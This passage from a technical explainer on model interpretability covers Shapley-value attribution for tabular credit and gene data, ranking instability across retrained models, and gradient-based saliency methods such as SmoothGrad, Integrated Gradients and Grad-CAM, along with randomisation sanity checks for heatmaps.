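where μᵢ is the column's average. Setting the column to its average changes the log odds by exactly this amount, so the test rewards the quantity that marginal values compute. It also assumes that an applicant can change one column at a time, although paying off a loan changes both the debt and the debt-to-income ratio. Still, the experiment shows why conditional scores make poor advice: they can send an applicant to work on a column that the model ignores.

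For the second kind, Chen and colleagues used measurements of gene activity in patients with leukaemia. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. A dropped gene gets a marginal value of zero even if it is one of the 40 used to simulate the response. Ranking genes by conditional values, which spread credit across the group, recovered more of those 40.

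A different model can achieve the same effect. Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated columns, did about as well with marginal values. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. If the aim is to learn about the data, changing the model may therefore be easier than changing the attribution method.

A refused loan applicant is in the first situation, since the lender's model made the decision. A regulator who suspects that a model reconstructs a protected characteristic from other columns can use conditional values, though Chen and colleagues point out that ordinary correlation analysis can also find columns that stand in for the characteristic.

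### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Whether a lender uses marginal or conditional values, correlated columns cause another problem when it retrains its model. Suppose two models fit the data equally well, one with f = x₁ and the other with g = x₂. At (2, 2) both return 2. The marginal scores are 2 and 0 for the first model, and 0 and 2 for the second. The conditional scores are closer together, at 1.2 and 0.8 for the first model and 0.8 and 1.2 for the second, but the order still reverses.

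In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) turned this observation into a theorem about global rankings, which order the columns by their average importance over a dataset, typically the mean absolute SHAP value. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places column j above column k whenever j has the higher importance in that model. It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model. It is complete if it orders every pair of columns without ties. This is unrelated to the other use of "complete", which means that the scores add up to the model's output.

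The theorem assumes that for two correlated columns j and k, training can produce one model in which j is more important and another in which k is. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. The proof is short:

1. A complete ranking must put one of the columns first, say j.
2. A stable ranking must then put j first for every model.
3. In some model k is more important, and a ranking faithful to that model must put k first.

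These requirements contradict each other, so no ranking can meet all three. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The central theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. The full project contains 305 verified theorems and lemmas, many of which rest on further assumptions about how models train. While writing it in Lean, they found two inconsistencies in the original assumptions. Earlier impossibility results for attribution, including those of Bilodeau and colleagues, do not cover retraining.

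The proof is simple, so its practical importance depends on how often real models have the Rashomon property. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of columns with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10 per cent of the models, meaning at least three of the 20. By this definition, 52 datasets (68 per cent) were unstable. The figure was 93 per cent among datasets with 20 or more columns, but a wide table contains hundreds of pairs, and one unstable pair is enough for it to count. The survey therefore shows that the problem is widespread, but not that most rankings are mostly unreliable.

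For correlation to cause reversals, the columns must also be about equally important. In LendingClub data, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age is about three times as important, and Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs. In simulated credit data, income and debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99 but changed order in only 8 per cent of comparisons.

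For the same model, applicant, background data and value function, an exact calculation always gives the same Shapley values, and the theorem doesn't change that. But individual explanations can change when the model does. In a simulation with five correlated income columns, Caraker and colleagues compared 25 retrained models and found that the main reason given to 43 per cent of refused applicants would depend on which model the lender used.

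Their remedy is to give up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different seeds and averages each column's mean absolute SHAP value across them. For f and g above, the two columns come out equal, and the report can describe them as tied. Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 models. On German Credit, using 25 models reduced reversals between the job and telephone ownership columns from 40 per cent to zero.

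Some pairs of columns need averages over many more models. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour cells with a correlation of 0.98 changed order 45 per cent of the time with single models and 30 per cent of the time with averages of 25. The reported rate fell to zero with averages of 50, but the experiment had only 50 models to draw on, so it was probably comparing the same models with themselves. The paper's formula gives about 120 models for this pair.

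Averaging also makes the ranking describe what models trained on these data tend to learn, rather than what one particular model learned. A tie between income and debt ratio is a fair summary of that tendency, but the model that refused an applicant may have used only one of them. An explanation of that decision still has to come from that model.

### Tabular foundation models

Conditional values are hard to compute in practice because v(S) requires a separate estimate for every set of columns. One way to get each estimate is to train a second model, by regression, to predict the original model's output from the columns in S, since the best such prediction is the conditional average. Eight columns require 254 of these regressions, excluding the empty and full sets, which is too many if each one means training a large neural network.

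Tabular foundation models are networks that take a table of labelled rows as context and predict the labels of new rows without further training. One of them, TabPFN, learned to do this from more than 100 million synthetic datasets. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used it to predict the explained model's outputs from each set of columns. The explained model can be of any kind.

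Olsen and Christensen tested the method on simulated data with eight normally distributed columns, for which they could calculate the true Shapley values. They used 1,000 rows for training and explained 250 others, with correlations between neighbouring columns of 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. TabPFN was more accurate than generative models of the data at the two higher correlations. Methods that assume normally distributed data did better still, but these data met that assumption, and the methods' accuracy dropped markedly on data with a different distribution.

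TabPFN was the most accurate method in most cases across all the simulations and five real datasets. Tree-based regressions were slightly better when the explained model's output changed in jumps, but they took much longer. The number of column sets still doubles with each extra column, so Olsen and Christensen used only small tables.

A lender might also use a tabular foundation model to make the predictions themselves. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, simulated data with known properties to find out whether such models identify the columns that matter. Their target was importance in the population, not the explanation of a single prediction, and they used four definitions of it. An example of theirs shows how far these can diverge. The outcome is the product of two independent columns, Z and W, plus noise, and a third column,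 Q, is merely correlated with Z. With a correlation of 0.8, the definitions give:

| Column | Part of the true formula | Predictive value alone | Value added to the other columns | Shapley importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Yes | 0 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| W | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Q | No | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

No column is useful alone, because predicting a product requires both factors. Q gets some Shapley importance because it can substitute for Z when Z is missing. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen do not regard this as an error, since Shapley importance is meant to share credit among columns that carry the same information.

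One study compared how well tabular foundation models, boosted trees and Elastic Net picked out the right columns, ranked them and estimated their relative importance. The foundation models were generally as good as the others and often better. Their clearest lead over boosted trees was in measuring how well a column predicts on its own. When measuring what a column adds to the others, their rankings and importance estimates were better on average, but they were often no better at picking out the right columns.

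### What analysts do with the explanations

All these definitions are meant to help someone make or check a decision. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters to the people who use the explanations which one is used, in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. They compared eight versions of Shapley values, including marginal and conditional values, fixed baselines of zero and of the average, and versions that compare a case with cases that received a different prediction. They trained networks to produce the scores for every version in the same way, so that speed and sampling error wouldn't influence the results.

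The study used five datasets, including loan applications and real financial transactions, and two kinds of model. Its 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. Each participant saw a model score and a bar chart of attributions, decided whether the case was risky, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The layout never changed, and participants did not know which version they were seeing. Some cases had no explanation, as a control.

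None of the eight versions made the analysts more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people trust a system more without deciding any better. Standard measures of explanation quality were little help in predicting which explanations the analysts preferred or found clear or useful. The zero baseline, for instance, scored best on a deletion test, where lower is better, with 0.11 compared with 0.19 for the average baseline.

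The study is weaker evidence about conditional values than about the other versions, because it only approximated the conditional distribution. It gave more weight to background rows that resembled the case, which is fast enough for a fraud team, but a more accurate estimate might have produced different explanations. However, the other versions did not have this limitation, and they did not improve accuracy either.

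## Gradients from a class score back to the pixels of a photograph

LIME and SHAP change a model's inputs and rerun it, which is practical for a loan application with twenty columns. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so changing each one separately would take 150,528 extra runs. Gradient methods instead make a single backward pass from the class score, which gives the effect of a small change to each number.

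*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses a photograph of a cat and a dog. The classifier, VGG-16, is a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors across the image. It learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Two of those classes fit this photograph, "tiger cat" (a striped cat) and "boxer" (a breed of dog). The photograph is a good test of saliency methods because the network computes a separate logit for each class, so if it can tell the animals apart, the heatmaps for the two classes should differ.

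### The raw gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model. If a class score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular photograph x₀, a linear function approximates its score S:

S(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

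The weights w are the gradient. Computing a heatmap from them takes four steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and store the output of every layer. This is the forward pass.
2. Start the backward pass at the logit for "tiger cat", with a derivative of 1.
3. Go back one layer at a time, multiplying by each layer's derivative as the chain rule requires, until the pixels are reached.
4. Each pixel now has three derivatives, for red, green and blue. Take the largest absolute value as its score.

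Suppose a network takes two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and computes h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and then the class score S = 3h. The max function is a ReLU, a common step in image networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When both pixels are 1, h is 1 and the score is 3. The derivative of the score is 3 with respect to h, so by the chain rule it is 3 × 2 = 6 with respect to x₁ and 3 × (−1) = −3 with respect to x₂. If 2x₁ − x₂ were negative, the ReLU would output zero and both pixel derivatives would be zero.

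Step 4 discards the sign of the derivative. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that this gives clearer pictures for ImageNet, possibly because the sign depends on the background. Brightening a ball makes it stand out more if it is white on a dark background and less if it is dark on a light one, though either ball is evidence for "ball".

To see whether large gradients fall on the object, Simonyan and colleagues turned their heatmaps into bounding boxes for the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, but Simonyan's group had trained their network only on class labels, not boxes. They also had to fill in the rest of each object by matching colours, because a heatmap may cover only the object's most distinctive part.

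### Noise and SmoothGrad

A raw gradient map looks speckled, with bright pixels scattered over both the object and the background. A few pixels have such large gradients that the rest of the map can appear almost black unless the software caps the extreme values. Smilkov and colleagues suggest capping them at the 99th percentile.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" considers two explanations for the speckle in gradient maps. The scattered pixels may really be central to the decision, or the gradient may change so quickly from one image to the next that its value at any single image is largely accidental. The paper tests the second explanation by adding noise too faint for a person to see and tracking the derivatives of the class score with respect to one pixel as the original image gradually changes into the noisy copy. The network classified every image along the way correctly,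 but the derivatives changed sharply.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off. Such jumps are likely in a network like VGG-16, which computes millions of ReLU outputs for each photograph, because even a tiny change to the image can switch many of them.

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) gives theoretical support for this explanation. It proves that in a plain ReLU network with random starting weights, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer. After 24 layers the correlation is below one ten-millionth, and the gradients resemble white noise. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. However, the proof covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training,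 so it may account for only part of the speckle in a trained classifier.

None of this makes the raw gradient wrong. It is the exact derivative at that photograph, but it is a poor description of how the network treats pictures that look the same to a person. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient maps M of many noisy copies:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and they saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. They compared the averaged maps with raw gradients by eye on a random sample of 200 images and judged the averaged maps consistently more coherent. This is evidence of plausibility but only weak evidence of faithfulness.

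The noise can also push pixels outside their valid range. A pure white pixel, for example, becomes brighter than white in half the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these invalid values add noise of their own, and found this extra noise in almost every SmoothGrad map, in proportions of up to 12.6 per cent.

### Guided backpropagation

SmoothGrad needs about 50 passes in each direction. An older method, guided backpropagation, produces sharp pictures with one. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced it to visualise which patterns activate a neuron inside a network. It changes the backward rule at each ReLU, so that negative signals stop there:

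| Input to the ReLU, forward pass | Signal reaching the ReLU, backward pass | Ordinary gradient sends on | Guided backpropagation sends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation does not produce a true gradient, as the paper notes, and its result can be badly wrong as an attribution. Shrikumar and colleagues build the guarantor function min(1, x₁ + x₂) from a single ReLU, as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). At (0.2, 0.2), well below the cap, both gradients are 1. But the signal that reaches the ReLU in the backward pass is −1, so guided backpropagation discards it and gives both inputs zero.

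For non-negative inputs, a developer could also build the function as max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Guided backpropagation then gives each input a score of 1 at both (0.2, 0.2) and (1, 1), although the true gradients at (1, 1) are zero. The scores therefore depend on how the developer built the network as well as on what it computes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that two networks with identical outputs should always get identical attributions. They call this property implementation invariance, which ordinary gradients satisfy and guided backpropagation violates.

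For the photograph of the cat and the dog, guided backpropagation draws fine outlines of both animals, and its pictures for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are nearly identical. Selvaraju and colleagues also showed 43 online workers heatmaps of photographs that contained two kinds of object and asked which one each heatmap depicted. With guided backpropagation, the workers were right 44 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

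Deng and colleagues report a mathematical proof that guided backpropagation recovers the input image and does not reflect the network's decision process. That would explain why its pictures look convincing. Randomising the network's weights tests the claim directly.

### Gradient times input

SmoothGrad and the raw gradient measure how sensitive the score is to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributes to it. In a linear model y = Σ wᵢxᵢ, the contribution of pixel i is wᵢxᵢ, its weight multiplied by its value. Gradient times input extends this to a deep network by multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value. In the two-pixel network above, this gives 6 and −3, which add up to the score of 3.

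*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The method therefore has a baseline of zero, even though the user never chooses one. Zero is black if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but it is the average training image if the developer first subtracted that image from each input, as Simonyan and colleagues did. An early form of relevance propagation gives the same scores as gradient times input, up to a constant factor.

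Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values usually gives a sharper-looking heatmap than the gradient alone, but some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge between black and white fur can appear in the heatmap even if the gradient is the same on both sides.

The estimate is good only if the network is close to linear between zero and the photograph. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a ReLU with a threshold of 10, which computes max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.99, gradient times input gives x a score of zero. At x = 10.01 it gives 10.01, although the output is only 0.01.

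### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Saturation causes the opposite error. At (1, 1), the guarantor function's gradient is zero, and multiplying it by the input still gives zero. SmoothGrad hardly helps. With a noise level of 0.2, only about one noisy copy in 5,000 has a sum below the cap, so an average over 50 copies will almost certainly be zero too.

Sundararajan and colleagues solve this by collecting gradients along a path from a baseline x′ to the photograph x. With a black baseline, the path is a series of copies of the photograph that brighten from black to normal. The score of pixel i is

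IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

where α is the fraction of the path covered. At α = 0.5, every pixel has half its normal brightness.

For the guarantor function, the output at each point (α, α) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is min(1, 2α). The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 until α reaches one half and 0 afterward, so its integral is 0.5. Multiplying this by the difference from the baseline, which is 1, gives x₁ a score of 0.5. By symmetry, x₂ also gets 0.5.

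Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere. A small step along the path changes each pixel in proportion to xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The output then changes by the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change times the output's derivative with respect to that pixel. Adding up all the steps gives f(x) − f(x′).

A computer replaces the integral with an average over m points:

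IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

With five points on the guarantor function, only those at 0.2 and 0.4 lie below the cap, so each input gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points, the total is 0.96. Users can therefore use completeness to check the calculation. If the scores don't add up, they need more points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct value.

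Shapley values satisfy completeness too, but the two methods can disagree. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ is always the smaller input along the straight path, so Integrated Gradients gives it the entire output of 1. The Shapley values are ½ for each input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective to prefer one answer. They argue for Integrated Gradients on images partly on practical grounds, since computing Shapley values for even one ordering of the pixels would require a separate run of the network for each pixel. Shapley values also require images with some pixels blacked out, and the network may respond strangely to these.

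The path of Integrated Gradients also contains strange images. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, found that the classifier Inception V4 saturates early on the path, so the largest gradients come from very dark versions of the photograph. Completeness can't show whether the network responds to these dark images as it does to ordinary ones, because the attribution scores add up correctly either way.

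The straight path also changes all pixels at the same rate. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) instead uses a path that changes the least important pixels first. For a photograph of a flower pot, its heatmap had less noise outside the pot.

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT handles saturation in a single backward pass by replacing derivatives with differences from a reference input. It takes much less computation, but it lacks implementation invariance.

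### The black baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a class score near zero and contains no trace of an object. A score near zero is not enough on its own, because a carefully altered photograph of a microscope can also have one for "elephant". For image classifiers they chose a black image, which most people would also see as empty.

But the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for any pixel that has the same colour as the baseline. With a black baseline, a pure black stripe on the cat scores zero, even if the network classified the image as "tiger cat" because of its stripes. Dark pixels also get smaller scores. If two pixels have the same average gradient but brightnesses of 0.05 and 1, the brighter one scores twenty times as much.

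Sturmfels and colleagues demonstrate the effect of the baseline with a photograph of a killer whale. With a black baseline, the heatmap leaves out the black parts of the animal. Changing the baseline to another colour leaves out pixels of that colour instead, even where they belong to the main object. In one sense this is correct, because a black pixel does not differ from a black baseline. The problem is that the calculation uses black to mean "absent", even though parts of the whale are black.

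A baseline need not be a single colour. Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives:

| Baseline | How to make it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | Move every colour value to the far end of its range | Contains much information about the photograph, so it is a poor stand-in for absence |
| Blurred photograph | Average each pixel with its surroundings | Underrates smooth areas, which blurring hardly changes |
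| Uniform noise | Give every pixel a random colour | Underrates pixels that happen to match the noise |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the photograph | Underrates pixels that the noise barely changes |
| Training images | Use other photographs from the training data | Needs more samples before the scores add up |

Averaging over many random baselines reduces the chance matches. When the baselines are training images, much like SHAP's background rows, this average is called expected gradients. The intermediate images are then blends of two photographs, so they too are unlike the training data.

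Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines by removing the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the test also removed pixels by blurring them. Using blur in both the baseline and the test biases the comparison, and the same kind of bias favoured feature ablation on tables.

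In a second test, Sturmfels and colleagues removed a box around the centre of each heatmap. All the baselines then performed about equally, and only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because the main object is usually in the middle of the photograph. They conclude that no baseline is clearly best.

They are also wary of choosing a baseline by looking at the heatmaps. In a set of handwritten digit images, they made the brightness of the top left corner encode the correct answer. A network trained on these images was more than 99 per cent accurate, and removing the corner patch showed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients highlighted the corner. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, traced the digit and looked like the better explanation.

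### Grad-CAM

All the methods so far score individual pixels. Grad-CAM scores larger regions, using the last convolutional layer of the network. Detectors in this layer respond to complex patterns such as parts of objects, and the layer still records where in the image each pattern occurs. In VGG-16 it has 512 channels, one for each detector. Each channel produces a feature map, a grid of 14 by 14 numbers that shows how strongly its detector responds at each position. The method has six steps:

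1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer.
2. Go backwards from the "tiger cat" logit and stop at that layer. This gives a gradient for each of the 196 positions in every channel.
3. Average the gradients within each channel to get its weight αₖ.
4. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight: Σ αₖAᵏ.
5. Replace negative values with zero.
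6. Enlarge the 14-by-14 result to the size of the photograph, filling in values between grid points by interpolation.

Suppose there are only two channels, one for striped fur and one for a dog's muzzle, on a grid of two by two. For "tiger cat" their weights are 0.5 and −0.4, and for "boxer" they are −0.2 and 0.6:

| Position | Striped fur | Muzzle | "Tiger cat" sum | "Tiger cat" heatmap | "Boxer" sum | "Boxer" heatmap |
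|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −1.2 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The feature maps are the same for both classes, but the weights differ, so the heatmaps differ. On the real photograph, Grad-CAM highlights only the cat for "tiger cat" and only the dog for "boxer".

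Setting negative values to zero limits the heatmap to regions that support the class, but it hides evidence against the class. To show that evidence, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients. The heatmap then marks regions whose removal would raise the network's confidence in the class.

Deng and colleagues place Grad-CAM in the same family as gradient times input because it multiplies an averaged gradient by a value, in this case a detector's response. A feature therefore counts as absent when its detector does not respond. This avoids the problem with black pixels, because a detector can respond strongly to black stripes. Saturation can still cause errors because Grad-CAM uses gradients from only one point. Averaging can also cause errors. If a pattern raises the score in one part of the image and lowers it in another, its gradients may cancel, leaving the channel with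 almost no weight.

Grad-CAM's main drawback is its low resolution. Each cell of the grid covers 16 by 16 pixels of the photograph, and its value depends on a considerably larger area. The heatmap can show that the network used the cat, but not whether it used the stripes or the ears. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore multiply the enlarged heatmap by the guided backpropagation picture. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, shows stripes on the cat and leaves out the dog. In the study with online workers, it raised the share of correct answers from 44 to 61 per cent. But its fine detail still comes from guided backpropagation, so there is much less reason to trust the lines within the region than the region itself, for which Grad-CAM provides good evidence.

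Grad-CAM also located objects somewhat better than raw gradients. When Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest highlighted region for the top predicted class, the error rate was 56.5 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent for raw gradients. To test faithfulness, they covered patches of 2,510 images and measured the change in the class score. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.25 for Grad-CAM and 0.17 for guided backpropagation. Even the higher correlation is weak, and covering a patch is an imperfect way to remove it.

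The coarse maps can still help find faults in training data. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. Its accuracy on new test images was only 82 per cent, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. This led them to check the training images, where 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, and accuracy rose to 90 per cent. More balanced training data would probably have helped whatever the heatmaps showed, so the improvement doesn't prove that the heatmaps were faithful.

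### Requirements and cost

Unlike LIME and KernelSHAP, gradient methods need access to the network's weights and internal layers. An outside auditor who can only submit photographs and read the answers can't use these methods. Grad-CAM also needs feature maps laid out as a grid, so it needs some adapting for transformers.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | What stands for "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|
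| Raw gradient | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | Zero, often black or the average image |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 | About 50 | Nothing |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 | A baseline chosen by the user |
| Expected gradients | 500 in the tests by Sturmfels and colleagues | 500 | Other training images |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | Part of 1 | A detector that does not respond |

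The model must also be differentiable almost everywhere. ReLU networks are, because their gradient is undefined only at the points where a ReLU switches. Decision trees are too, but their output is constant between splits, so their gradient is zero wherever it exists, and Integrated Gradients would miss the jumps that make up the whole prediction.

Finally, the inputs have to vary continuously. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but there is no word halfway between "good" and "bad". Networks that process text first turn each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gradient methods work on those numbers instead. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the baseline for text, though they acknowledge that, unlike a black image, it isn't a valid input.

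## Randomising a network's weights to test its heatmaps

A heatmap that explains a network's decision should change if the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, recomputing the heatmap for the same photograph and measuring how much it changed. For a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new attribution. An edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, does not use the network, so its output would stay the same.

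### Random weights and shuffled labels

The main version of the test, cascading randomisation, destroys the network from the top down:

1. Compute the heatmap of the trained network.
2. Give random weights to the top layer, which produces the logits, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down while the layers above it stay random, and continue until no trained weights are left.
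4. Compare the heatmap from each stage with the original.

This took 17 stages for the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the rest trained, to see how much a heatmap depends on each layer.

A separate test keeps the training procedure the same but shuffles the labels. Adebayo and colleagues did this with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. A network trained on random labels can't learn what a 3 looks like, but it can memorise the label given to each image. The networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of their training images and did no better than guessing on new ones. If a method produces the same heatmap for such a network as for one trained on the true labels, the heatmap can't explain how images and labels are related.

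The test used four measures of similarity between heatmaps. Two are rank correlations between the pixel scores, one using the signed scores and the other using their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two heatmaps window by window, and the HOG measure compares the directions of their edges. For real heatmaps compared with pure noise, all four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

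| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Breaks up into separate regions |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline of the object stays | Signs change, digit stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes somewhat, still highlights the digit |

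Guided Grad-CAM's heatmaps, which get their fine detail from guided backpropagation, also hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the raw gradient and Grad-CAM pass the test and the two guided methods fail. However, on one measure, SSIM, Grad-CAM's heatmaps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the guided methods did.

In the most worrying example, an Inception v4 network had learned to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same heatmap for this network as for one with entirely random weights.

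### Edges without learning

To explain why an untrained network can produce a picture of edges, Adebayo and colleagues analyse a single-layer network. It slides one filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In an evenly lit area, all the nearby ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some ReLUs can switch off, so the gradient can change there.

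Take part of a long row of pixels in which the brightness jumps from 1 to 5, and a filter with the arbitrary weights 2, −3 and 2:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter output | 1 | 1 | 9 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

At the first bright pixel the filter gives 2 × 1 − 3 × 5 + 2 × 5 = −3, so the ReLU there switches off. This changes the gradient at that pixel and its two neighbours, while everywhere else it is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. The gradient therefore marks the edge even though the filter is untrained. Guided backpropagation gives the same values here because the signal reaching each ReLU in the backward pass is positive.

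In a deep random network, the raw gradient resembles noise, but guided backpropagation discards negative signals, which probably leaves the edges more visible. According to an analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, which Adebayo and colleagues cite, guided backpropagation can still recover the input image when the weights are random.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input keep the outline of the object for a simpler reason, because both multiply by the pixel values. Suppose four pixels have values of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. If a trained network has gradients of 2, 3, −2 and 3, gradient times input gives scores of 0, 0.3, −1 and 3. If a random network has gradients of −3, 2, 3 and −2, the scores are 0, 0.2, 1.5 and −2. Both networks rank the pixels in the same order by absolute score, so the rank correlation is 1, but it is −0.8 when the signs are kept.

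Whether Integrated Gradients passes depends on how one draws the heatmap. On Inception v3, the correlation between its signed heatmaps before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested were sensitive to random weights, except those that modify the gradient in the backward pass.

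### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a heatmap can stay similar after the weights are randomised because of the task rather than the method. On MNIST, for example, a trained network responds to the digit because the digit determines the label, while a random network may respond to it because the image contains nothing else. Correct heatmaps for the two networks could then look alike. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem, since many show a single object in the centre.

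They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of what a random one responds to. In one, they cut off the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. In another, they joined two photographs in each image, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always took the label from a fixed group of classes that included espresso but not baboon. Guided backpropagation and the raw gradient each highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for the random one.

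Yona and Greenfeld support this with example heatmaps, not similarity scores. Their task is also easier than the photograph of a cat and a dog, for which guided backpropagation produced nearly the same heatmap for either class. Their network had learned to ignore baboons, while VGG-16 has logits for both cats and dogs. Guided backpropagation may be able to show which parts of an image a network uses without showing which class they support.

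### Noise and leftover signal

Another objection starts from conflicting test results. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and tracked the drop in the prediction. Guided backpropagation did much better than the raw gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although all three beat it in the randomisation test. Blurring mainly removes edges and texture, which may favour a method that draws edges, but Binder and colleagues also found two problems in the randomisation test.

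The first is that noise gets an excellent score. One of the two factors in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two heatmaps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Independent noise has a covariance of zero, so this factor is close to zero, which counts as high sensitivity to the weights. Two heatmaps with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 get about 0.5, even if they are right to share some structure. Raw gradients benefit from this because they are noisy.

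The second problem is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers trained. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful heatmap should give the lake a score of zero before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues saw this in VGG-16 when they randomised only the layers above the twelfth.

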